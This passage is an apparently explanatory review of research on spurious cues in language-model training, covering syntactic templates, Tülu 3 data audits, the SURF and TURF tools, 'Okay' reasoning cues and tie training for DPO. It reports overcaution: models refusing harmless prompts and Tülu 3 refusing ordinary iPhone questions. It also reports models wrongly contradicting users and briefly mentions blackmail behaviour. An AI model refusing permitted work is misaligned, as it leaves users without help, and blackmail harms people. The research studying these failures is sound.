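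They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, then tested the facts with the template for each fact's own relation (in-domain) and with one from a different domain (cross-domain). The table shows the percentage of correct completions from the instruction-tuned models, with the in-domain figure before the arrow and the cross-domain figure after it.

| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
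|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93 → 42 | 91 → 40 | 90 → 41 | 24 → 25 | 53 → 44 |
| 7B | 92 → 51 | 91 → 43 | 90 → 49 | 22 → 27 | 75 → 63 |
| 13B | 94 → 40 | 93 → 42 | 93 → 56 | 13 → 24 | 84 → 50 |

The 13B model's accuracy on exact prompts fell by 54 points when they used another domain's template, although the facts were the same. With templates from the same domain, it did as well on antonym prompts as on synonym prompts, even though the antonyms were supposed to change the meaning. Models that had not been instruction-tuned before the experiment gave similar results.

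Within a domain, the larger models depended less on the familiar template. Switching from the exact wording to a paraphrase lowered the 1B model's score by 40 points, the 7B model's by 17 and the 13B model's by only 10. Shaib and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't help, which is true of the drop between domains but not of the drop from paraphrasing within one.

The disfluent scores are also lower than the Paris example suggests. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often still gave the correct answer to complete nonsense. But in the synthetic experiment, no model answered more than 28 percent of the disfluent prompts correctly.

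### When a drop counts as reliance on templates

Shaib and colleagues set two conditions for inferring that a model relies on a template's association with a domain. The model must do well on prompts that keep the meaning (exact and synonym), because otherwise it may not have learned the task. It must also do much better in-domain than cross-domain, because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well on both.

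To measure performance in a domain, they add the average for prompts that keep the meaning to the average for prompts that break it (antonym and disfluent). Their formula uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer, but accuracy can stand in for it here. For the 13B model, the in-domain total is

(0.94 + 0.93)/2 + (0.93 + 0.13)/2 = 0.935 + 0.53 = 1.465.

The cross-domain total is 0.41 + 0.40 = 0.81, which leaves a gap of about 0.66, so the model meets both conditions.

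These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. In their guide to interpreting the scores, Shaib and colleagues expect a model that relies on templates to do well in-domain on both antonym and disfluent prompts, but OLMo-2 did well only on the antonyms. They interpret the low disfluent scores as a sign that models can separate meaning from grammar once a sentence stops making sense.

### Other explanations for the same scores

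The cross-domain drop rules out the explanation that OLMo-2 had only memorised pairs such as Paris and France, which it had surely seen together many times. As Shaib and colleagues argue, a model that had only memorised pairs would do well with any template. OLMo-2 could still recall possible answers and use the template to help choose among them.

The unnatural wording is a more serious problem. Shaib and colleagues chose vague phrases on purpose, because "is located in" would reveal that the answer is a place. They also checked and corrected the prompts that a language model had helped to write. But Paris has a fundamental association with France, Europe and the Seine, so the wording no longer shows which relation is meant. The template is then almost the only clue to the relation, and a model has to use it to do well on the training data. Some of the cross-domain errors look reasonable.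 Given Catalonia in a prompt from the relation "instance of", which asks what kind of thing something is, OLMo-2 answered "province" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". Others were plain mistakes, such as "river" for Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department.

It is also hard to change a sentence's meaning and grammar independently. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that separating them completely is difficult, but argue that a part-of-speech template can plausibly carry many meanings. That is true, but not all their antonym prompts have the opposite meaning. The prompt for countries has the place "lack a superficial detachment" with its country, which means the place is attached to it. Even a clearly negated prompt would have no correct completion, so "France" may be as good a guess as any.

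Another possible explanation is that OLMo-2 relied on small words. The exact, synonym and antonym prompts for countries all contain "is", "to" and "a" in the same positions, while the disfluent prompt keeps only "to". A model that recognised the country relation by these words would do well on the first three versions and badly on the disfluent one, as OLMo-2 did. Nonsense prompts that keep the small words would help distinguish this rule from one based on parts of speech.

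The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to use a sentence's form to decide which relation is meant. It is much weaker evidence that a model will rely on form over wording when the wording states the relation clearly, since the training sentences never stated it clearly.

### Existing models and the Flan data

Real instructions usually state the task, so testing on them avoids the vague wording. Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on parts of Flan, including Sentiment140, which asks for the sentiment of tweets, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. They didn't know which templates each model had seen with which items, so they used the model's answers as a proxy. For example, if a model got an item right with templates 1, 2 and 4 but wrong with 3 and 5, they counted the first group as in-domain and the second as cross-domain. They dropped items that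 the model got right with every template, then tested the other four versions of each prompt.

The table gives some of the results in the same form as before:

| Model | Sentiment140, synonym | Sentiment140, antonym | Sentiment140, disfluent | e-SNLI, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 61 → 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 53 → 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 44 → 21 |
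| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 84 → 81 |

Most of the synonym scores fall sharply, but the researchers' grouping method would produce a drop anyway. Suppose a model gets the exact version of template 3 wrong for a reason unrelated to the template's domain. Template 3 then counts as cross-domain, and the model will probably get the synonym version wrong for the same reason. Models also fail more often on hard items, so those items contribute more prompts to the cross-domain group. Grouping templates by the dataset they came from, rather than by the model's success, would avoid both problems.

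The researchers could confirm that only one of the four models, OLMo-2-7B, had trained on these data, and its scores fit their account poorly. On Sentiment140, it did well in-domain on synonyms but not on antonyms or nonsense. According to their guide, that pattern suggests that the model ties particular words, rather than a template, to a domain. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on Flan.

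In other cases the effect was absent or reversed. Llama-4-Maverick's e-SNLI scores barely changed between groups, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. But a prompt with a nonsensical instruction still contains the two sentences, and a capable model may guess what to do with them. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4o-mini's antonym score rose from 47 percent in-domain to 70 percent cross-domain.

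Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models or any remedy. According to Zewe, they are considering adding a wider variety of templates to the training data. Variety within each subject may not be enough. If geography questions come in 20 templates that no other subject uses, a model could still identify the subject from any one of them. To separate template from subject, the data would need questions on different subjects that share a template.

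### When the form of the answer changes

Later evidence suggests that tuned models also depend on the form of their own answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or the word "the", to 40 ordinary requests, such as for explanations or advice. In paired comparisons, the restricted answers of seven instruction-tuned models were 14 to 48 percent less comprehensive. One answer by Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 685 tokens to 297 when the prompt banned commas.

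The models could write fuller answers within the rules. When three of them answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the restriction, the rewrite was 59 to 96 percent as long as the unrestricted answer. Answers that followed the restriction from the start were 13 to 52 percent as long. Judges preferred the unrestricted answer 77 to 100 percent of the time for the tuned models and 45 to 59 percent of the time, close to chance, for the untuned versions of the same three models.

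Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's competence to a narrow set of surface forms. The comparison with untuned models suggests that tuning is the source, although the untuned models may also have had less to lose if their unrestricted answers were poorer. The comparison doesn't show which rule the tuned models learned. If requests with style restrictions usually had short answers in the tuning data, the rule "be brief when the user restricts the style" would also fit those data, and it would produce the same short answers without depending on commas or "the".

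## The Tülu 3 instruction data and the habits it taught

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made the Tülu 3 models in 2024 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, and it released all the data it used. Companies rarely publish their tuning data, so outsiders can seldom check where a model's habits come from. With Tülu 3, researchers can look up the examples behind a habit and retrain a model without them.

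### A mix of separate datasets

The SFT data for Tülu 3 contain 939,344 prompts, according to Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*. The developers first built a separate mix for each skill, such as mathematics or coding, and then combined them. Some of the datasets are:

| Dataset | Prompts | Share of the mix | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona math | 149,960 | 16.0% | generated math problems, many about an invented character |
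| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | 11.4% | programming tasks |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 10.6% | conversations with real users |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | 6.8% | math problems, many solved with Python |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 1.2% | requests that a model should not simply go along with |

Instruction data seldom show where a behaviour should stop. A coding dataset, for example, pairs requests for code with code, and its makers have no reason to include similarly worded prompts that call for plain prose. Other datasets in the mix contain prompts that call for prose, but their makers had different purposes and writing habits. The model can therefore learn to recognise which dataset a prompt resembles and answer in that dataset's manner. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training, because each dataset is a separate chunk of the whole.

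The Ai2 team guarded against one case of this. CoCoNot includes some contrastive prompts, which look like requests the model should refuse but which it should answer, and Lambert and colleagues found that they reduced unnecessary refusals. These prompts distinguish the rule "refuse harmful requests" from the rule "refuse requests that sound harmful". The team also found that the safety data had little effect on the model's other skills, but they measured this with benchmark scores, which would hardly change if a habit appeared with only one kind of question.

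### SURF: searching for misplaced behaviour

The difficulty in finding such habits is that nobody knows which prompts to try. Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) for this purpose. It works with short descriptions of prompts, called attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model had extracted these from the Tülu 3 prompts. The user describes a kind of failure, for example contradicting someone who is right, and SURF then proceeds in rounds:

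1. It picks up to five attributes at random and has a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. It typically makes 360 prompts this way.
2. It sends each prompt to the model under test. A judge, which is another language model, scores the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure. Scores above 70 mean an unambiguous failure.
3. It adds the results to a list and keeps only the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
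4. It gives each attribute a weight based on that list and starts again, now picking attributes in proportion to their weights.

The weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = Σ s_j × 1[a ∈ A_j],

where s_j is the score of the j-th prompt on the list, A_j is the set of attributes used to write it, and the bracket equals 1 if a is in that set and 0 if it isn't. In other words, the weight is the total score of the listed prompts that have the attribute. Here is an invented list of three prompts:

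| Prompt | Score | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | yes-or-no question, science |
| 2 | 75 | yes-or-no question, historical person |
| 3 | 30 | science, in Russian |

"Yes-or-no question" gets a weight of 90 + 75 = 165, "science" gets 120, "historical person" gets 75 and "in Russian" gets 30. The weights total 390, so the next round picks "yes-or-no question" 42 percent of the time and "in Russian" 8 percent of the time.

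The weights don't isolate a cause. "Science" gets most of its weight from prompt 1, which may have failed only because it was a yes-or-no question. An attribute that does well early appears in more of the later prompts, which gives it more chances to gain weight, so separate searches settle on different kinds of prompt. Murray and colleagues usually run 15 searches in parallel to get a variety.

### What the failure rates mean

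SURF needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. The table shows the percentage of the prompts SURF returned that produced each failure. "Ignoring distress" is short for a wider category, in which the model focuses on the task and neglects the user's other needs.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring distress | Wrongly contradicting | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
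| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These percentages describe prompts selected by a search, not ordinary use. SURF runs 15 parallel searches of 5 to 15 rounds each, with 360 prompts a round, so it tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts. Each percentage refers to the 75 it returns. GPT-5.1's 100 percent means SURF found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, which is almost no evidence of how often users met such refusals. The comparison with Tülu 3 may also be uneven, because the attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts and may be best at exposing its weaknesses. All the commercial models in the study now have newer successors.

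However, the failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 responses to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except for the search for unneeded mathematics, which had found little.

Small changes in wording can still change the model's answer. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In a follow-up with 20 attempts per wording, it said "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which wordings failed. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in the company's own apps, greatly reduced but did not eliminate the failures that SURF found.

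### TURF: from a failure to the training prompts

For Tülu 3, the researchers could then look for the cause with their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features). First, a language model describes every training prompt with ten attributes and every response with ten more. An embedding model turns each attribute into a list of numbers, so that attributes with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 9.4 million prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, placing "informal tone" and "casual register", for instance, in the same group.

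Given a prompt and a bad response, TURF works backwards:

1. A judge lists ten attributes of the response without knowing what was wrong with it. A judge that knew would tend to write something unhelpful, such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. A second judge, which does know, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
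4. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs among them.
5. It reports the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

In one case, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer full of code. Among the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 847 had prompts that mentioned a programming concept and 3 had prompts in Korean, so the mention of a programming concept probably triggered the answer.

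The count covers only the prompts that received such responses, so it doesn't show what share of all prompts with the feature received them. If 90 percent of all training prompts were polite, about 900 of any 1,000 matches would have polite prompts, and TURF could report politeness as the trigger for almost anything. The large number of groups makes this less likely, since an average group contains only about 376 of the 9.4 million attributes. But some groups are much larger than others, and TURF doesn't correct for size, so its result is a hypothesis to test.

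### Inventions that the model denied

The clearest case comes from CoCoNot, where about 250 prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Each response correctly says that the person did not invent it. The intended rule is to reject the question if the attribution is false, but the responses also fit a rule that rejects any question about when someone invented something. When users asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly answered that he did not invent it.

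These prompts make up 0.03 percent of the mix, or about one in 3,800. Someone who read 1,000 prompts at random would have only a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one. A reader who did see one would find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that the mix lacks true attributions with the same wording.

Murray and colleagues retrained the model, varying the number of these examples and the number of added examples that accept true attributions. The model denied fewer true attributions when trained on fewer examples of false attributions or more examples of true ones. It still rejected over 90 percent of false attributions in every run, so both changes largely preserved the intended behaviour. Because changing the training data changed the habit, this is causal evidence that the data produced it.

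When Murray and colleagues left out the other CoCoNot prompts, the model denied fewer true inventions overall. Those prompts cover other subjects, but they also teach the model to push back against the user. The habit came partly from the combination of the 250 examples and thousands of others, so testing only the 250 would have underestimated it.

The rule that the model learned may be even narrower than "reject invention questions". Placing any earlier exchanges before the question made false denials less common. This was true even when the earlier exchanges were themselves rejections of false inventions. In training, the invention questions came at the start of a conversation, and Murray and colleagues suspect that a question with a history no longer resembles them closely enough. (Prompts added during training can also limit a habit, as a later section explains.)

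Other small groups of examples had similar effects. In several training examples, the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. Tülu 3 then refused a range of harmless questions about that phone. Another set of 220 prompts teaches the model that Ai2 created it, and Tülu 3 sometimes said that Ai2 had created other companies' models too.

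Some bad habits come from training examples that show the wrong behaviour, rather than from ambiguous data. For the question "How can I ignite passion for reading in my child?", the training response is a short story about a boy named Alex. There are many more like it, and Tülu 3 answered simple questions with fiction about 8 percent of the time. These examples fit the learned rule but not the intended one, so a careful reader could spot them one at a time, which is impossible with the invention questions.

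### Code, LaTeX and one-word answers

For three further habits, Murray and colleagues found a matching pattern in the data but did not retrain the model without it.

The first habit is writing code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset. When prompts used such formal words, the model sometimes wrote code to solve a problem about language. TURF linked this behavior to formal wording, with 831 matches out of 1,000. The evidence is only correlational. Murray and colleagues did not report replacing the formal words with plain ones to see whether the model stopped writing code.

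The second involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In NuminaMath, 23 percent of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07 percent in the mix's other math datasets, and 65 percent of the responses use sympy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it makes up the program's output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math questions without changing their meaning. The model then used sympy 50 percent more often, and its accuracy fell because the made-up outputs were often wrong. RLVR on math problems did not remove the habit.

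The third comes from tasks that ask a model to extract information from a text. Their prompts have a standard layout, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and headings such as "Context:", and usually require a very short answer. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3 stopped writing out its reasoning, its responses shrank by 70 percent on average, often to a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent. As with the sentence templates in the previous section, the form of the prompt influenced how the model interpreted the task.

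The last two experiments changed only the surface of the prompt, so the LaTeX and the layout must have caused the change in the responses. The link to the training data is still correlational. The researchers also tested the layout on Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, and its answers hardly changed, so the layout did not simply make the questions harder. But Qwen2 also differs from Tülu 3 in its pre-training, so a Tülu 3 model retrained without the extraction tasks would be a better comparison. The LaTeX experiment had no comparison model, and clumsy notation might confuse any model a little.

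Later training and larger models did not reliably remove such habits. Ai2 published versions of Tülu 3 from after SFT, DPO and the final RLVR stage. Murray and colleagues followed several habits through these stages, such as giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but in general they did not disappear. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same SFT data, and all three picked up the habits. The smallest model showed them most consistently.

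### "I hope it is correct"

SURF and TURF start from a model's behaviour. An audit can also start from the data and look for unexpected correlations between prompts and responses before anyone trains a model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for Tülu 3 in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a language model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran each prompt and response through Llama and recorded which features became active anywhere in the text. Llama is used only to label the text, so it can differ from the model that wrote the text and the model that will be trained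 on it.

They then measured how strongly each pair of features goes together, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−ln p(x,y)).

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of examples with each feature, and p(x,y) is the share with both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that, of 10,000 examples, 1,000 have a list in the prompt, 800 have a response that expresses hope, and 700 have both. If the two features were unrelated, only 80 examples would have both. The formula gives ln(0.07/0.008)/(−ln 0.07) = 2.17/2.66, or about 0.82.

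Most strong correlations are uninteresting. For example, texts about dogs also tend to mention pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of features whose descriptions have little to do with each other. In a sample of 10,000 Tülu 3 examples, features for math, lists and LaTeX in the prompt correlated with a feature for hope in the response. This happened because the responses to many math problems ended with "I hope it is correct", a format the developers had told the model that generated the data to use. A language model that read the same sample in batches and looked for correlations missed this one.

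To find out what triggers the phrase, they gave Tülu 3 new prompts with different combinations of features. The model used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and to some extent this was true even of coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the underlying model, never used it. (LaTeX was one of the features linked to the phrase, so it can hardly be as rare outside NuminaMath as the 0.07 percent suggests, unless that figure rests on a narrow definition.)

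Murray and colleagues found the same phrase independently and confirmed the cause by retraining. It occurs in over 100,000 examples and in 93 percent of the two-part problems. When they removed it from all the training responses, the model never produced it. When they mixed problems with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

The phrase is harmless, but it shows what this kind of audit can detect. A random sample of 10,000 examples would contain over 1,000 with the phrase but only two or three of the invention questions. Jiang and colleagues recovered artificial correlations that they had planted in just 10 of 1,000 texts, but even those were about 40 times as common as the invention questions are in Tülu 3. Starting from the model's behaviour seems more promising for a habit learned from so few examples.

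### Making "chicken" a cue for reasoning

In these cases, a feature of the prompt affects the response. The first words of a response can also affect the rest of it, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026). They studied Olmo-3-7B, a newer Ai2 model, before any instruction tuning. It solved 42 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. When they made every response start with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75 percent.

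"Okay" contains no advice about mathematics, but it opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's mid-training data. (Mid-training is a stage between general pre-training and instruction tuning.) To test whether this association causes the effect, Wang and colleagues went back to an earlier version of the model and repeated a shortened mid-training on edited data. Everything else stayed the same, including the order of the data. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, by the word that opens the response:

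| Mid-training data | "Chicken" | "Okay" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | not given here |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Also, "Question:" replaced with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts | not given here | 0.2 |

Replacing the word throughout the data made "chicken" work about as well as "okay" as a cue. With the original data, a response that opened with "Chicken" tended to drift away from the given problem, in one case into an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The retrained model solved the given problem and still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts.

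"Okay" still worked as a cue after the researchers removed it from mid-training. The model became extremely unlikely to begin with "Okay" on its own, but it still reasoned when the researchers supplied the word, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. Only the second edit, which gave "okay" a competing use, ended the effect. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt.

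A similar edit changed the effect of an instruction. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6 to 17 percent. "Think step by step" reached 15 percent with the same model. An instruction can therefore work partly because of the text that appears with it in the training data, and not only because of its meaning.

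The edits changed mid-training data, so they don't show that instruction data would have the same effect. Whether a cue works also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, the model underlying the smallest Tülu 3. They suspect that cues are especially strong in models trained on many synthetic reasoning examples with similar openings.

### When removing examples does not help

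The invention questions suggest that a habit could be removed simply by finding and deleting the examples responsible for it. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried this on broader habits, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a mid-trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, scored each example for its likely contribution to a habit, removed the top-scoring 10 or 25 percent, and trained again.

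For nearly every habit, with refusal the one clear exception, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model validate feelings any less. Deleting all the bold markup from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

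The scoring methods can work on other data. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless examples. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9 percent, while removing the half that a language model had picked out reduced it to zero.

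More likely, the model already had most of these habits before fine-tuning. Its mid-training data included the Tülu 3 data and other material written in the style of an assistant. Training on coding problems alone also brought out all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning mostly shifts the model into the role of an assistant, and that the habits come with the role. Their runs were small and adjusted only a limited set of added weights, so full-scale training could produce different results. But the result is consistent with the "okay" experiment, where deleting a word from one stage of training left an association from an earlier stage intact.

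Replacing responses may work where deleting examples fails. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that, for small sets of prompts, using responses from a different model removed two unwanted behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail, while dropping the same prompts did not. A new response gives the model a different behaviour to learn for that prompt, whereas deleting the example leaves the model with whatever it had learned before.

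## Preference pairs in which the better answer carries an irrelevant mark

Tülu 3's developers taught it odd habits by accident, so researchers had to look for the cues afterwards. Shuieh and colleagues, whose altered arithmetic problems the opening section described, planted their cues. They trained Llama models of three sizes on mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions that constrain the answer. The cue affected either 10 or 90 percent of the data. They used SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which resembles DPO but learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They compared 162 checkpoints in total.

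Some datasets had feature ambiguity, meaning that the correct answers carried an irrelevant mark. Others had distributional narrowness, meaning that the examples covered only a narrow range, like the arithmetic problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5.

More contamination often lowered models' performance, but sometimes did no harm. The preference methods, DPO and KTO, were more robust in mathematics, while SFT did better on questions about documents. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task and every kind of cue.

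These scores are hard to interpret because a model can lose accuracy without relying on the cue. For example, if 90 percent of the training problems have answers from 1 to 5, the model gets less practice with larger numbers. The wrong answers would be more informative than the score. If the correct answer is 12, a reply of 5 suggests that the model learned to give 5 whenever the result is more than 5, while a reply of 13 is probably an ordinary mistake.

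The comparison between methods has a similar problem, because the methods probably differ in how well they teach each task, whatever the cue. In mathematics, DPO and KTO were more robust to planted marks than SFT, although one would expect the marks to do them more damage. SFT shows the model only good responses, so a model that imitates them learns to write a correct answer and the mark together. In preference training, the model can learn to favor the mark instead of correctness. Suppose the better answer has the mark in 90 percent of pairs and the worse answer never does. Choosing the marked answer, and guessing when there is none, picks the better answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent if only 10 percent of the pairs have the mark. A cleaner test would offer each model a correct answer without the mark and a wrong one with it.

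### Two weights that grow together

A small linear model can illustrate what preference training does with such a mark. The model gives each answer a score of a × correctness + b × mark, where both features are 0 or 1. In DPO, the score reflects how much more likely the answer has become since training began. If one answer scores m points higher than the other, the model's probability that it is better is σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Training adjusts a and b to make the preference labels more probable.

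In every training pair, the better answer is correct and marked, and the worse one is neither. If the model gives weight a to correctness and weight b to the mark, the better answer scores higher by a + b. Each training step adds the same amount, 1 − σ(a + b), to both weights (with a learning rate of 1). Starting from zero, both rise to 0.50, then 0.77, then 0.95, and they stay equal however long training continues. Because a − b = 0, the model gives the same score to a correct answer without the mark and a wrong answer with it.

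The equality depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If the mark had a value of 2 instead of 1, its weight would grow twice as fast and its effect on the score would be four times as large, so the marked wrong answer would score higher. The effect grows with the square of the feature's value, as feature strength did in the linear probes.

We can also add tied pairs, in which both answers are correct, only one has the mark, and a coin flip decides which is labelled "better". Their scores differ by b, the weight on the mark. If b is 1, a label that favours the marked answer raises b by 0.27, while the opposite label lowers it by 0.73, because the model's prediction was further from that label. On average, b falls by 0.23. At b = 0, the two labels cancel out. The ties never change a, the weight on correctness, because both answers are equally correct. The ordinary pairs keep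 pushing both weights up, but this push fades as a grows, so b ends up close to zero and correctness determines which answer scores higher when it conflicts with the mark.

### What unlimited correct data can and cannot fix

In the example, the mark and correctness always coincide, so more data of the same kind obviously can't help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training also gives weight to spurious features when the correlation is imperfect, even with unlimited and correctly labeled data. Their theory makes these assumptions:

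- Changing a spurious feature, with the relevant ones held fixed, does not change which answer people prefer.
- The model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features.
- Differences in scores stay small, so a straight line is a good approximation to σ.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others.

Let q be the difference in quality between the better and the worse answer, and k the difference in the mark. With DPO's strength setting β at 1, the approximate solution satisfies

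a × mean(q²) + b × mean(qk) = 2 × mean(q)

a × mean(qk) + b × mean(k²) = 2 × mean(k).

Moya and colleagues identify two ways the mark can gain weight. Mean spurious bias occurs when better answers have more of the mark on average, so mean(k) is not zero and the first training step already moves b in that direction. Correlation leakage occurs when mean(qk) is not zero, and it can give the mark a weight even if better and worse answers have the same amount of it on average. For example, suppose better answers are longer when they are much better, but shorter when they are only slightly better. If the average length difference is zero, the equations give length a *negative* weight.

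Here is an invented dataset in which every label is right and the mark accompanies the better answer 80 percent of the time:

| Quality difference | Mark difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 40% |
| 1 | −1 | 10% |
| 3 | +1 | 40% |
| 3 | −1 | 10% |

The means are 2 for q, 0.6 for k, 5 for q², 1.2 for qk and 1 for k². The solution is a = 0.72 and b = 0.34, so an answer with the mark scores higher than an unmarked answer that is up to 0.47 units better. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions doesn't change the means, so the weights also stay the same.

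But if every quality difference is 1, the two channels cancel exactly and the equations give a = 2 and b = 0, although the mark is just as good a predictor as before. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the weight is only "generically" nonzero. One important exception occurs when people choose the better answer with probability σ(q), up to some scale, which is the standard model of human preferences. A score based on quality alone then predicts their choices as well as any score can, so a fully trained linear model with unlimited data gives the mark no weight.

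The approximation also matters because the scores in the example with two sizes of quality difference differ by as much as 2.5, which is not small. Since the labels are never wrong, exact training would keep increasing the weights, and the weight on quality would very slowly grow relative to the weight on the mark. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who considered only the relevant features. The spurious weights rose, then gradually fell, but after 15,000 steps they were still larger than the theory predicted.

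The theory therefore doesn't show that a spurious feature must keep its weight, and it is consistent with the opening section's result that more data helps against an imperfect cue. The weight persists if quality alone can't explain the labels, for example because the model has only imperfect information about quality. This was the case in an experiment with a small neural network, where the relevant features were noisy measurements of a hidden quality and the spurious features were correlated with that quality. The best predictor uses both kinds of feature, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. When the correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to a summary by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. Real preference data probably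 resemble this case more than the exceptions, because a model rarely has perfect information about what makes an answer good.

### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is tie training, which adds pairs of equal value with random labels, as in the small linear model. The DPO procedure itself does not change. Under further assumptions, including equally varied spurious features and a stability condition, the spurious weights shrink to at most

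α / (α + (1 − α)r)

of their former size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and r measures how much the spurious features vary within ties compared with ordinary pairs. If r = 5, making a tenth of the data ties reduces the weights to at most 64 percent, and making a quarter of it ties reduces them to at most 37.5 percent.

In the neural network experiment with 32,000 pairs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25 to about 70 percent when a quarter of the pairs were ties. With few pairs, ties made little visible difference.

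The main test with a language model used invented hotels. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels, whose value depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the number of employees, were almost perfectly correlated with value during training. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
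|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The ties added data, which could have helped for other reasons. But both versions with ties had the same amount, so the 10-point difference between them in the last column must come from the kind of tie. In the bottom row, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, though a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well in both cases. Either the test sets differed in difficulty or training had made the model somewhat disfavor the details.

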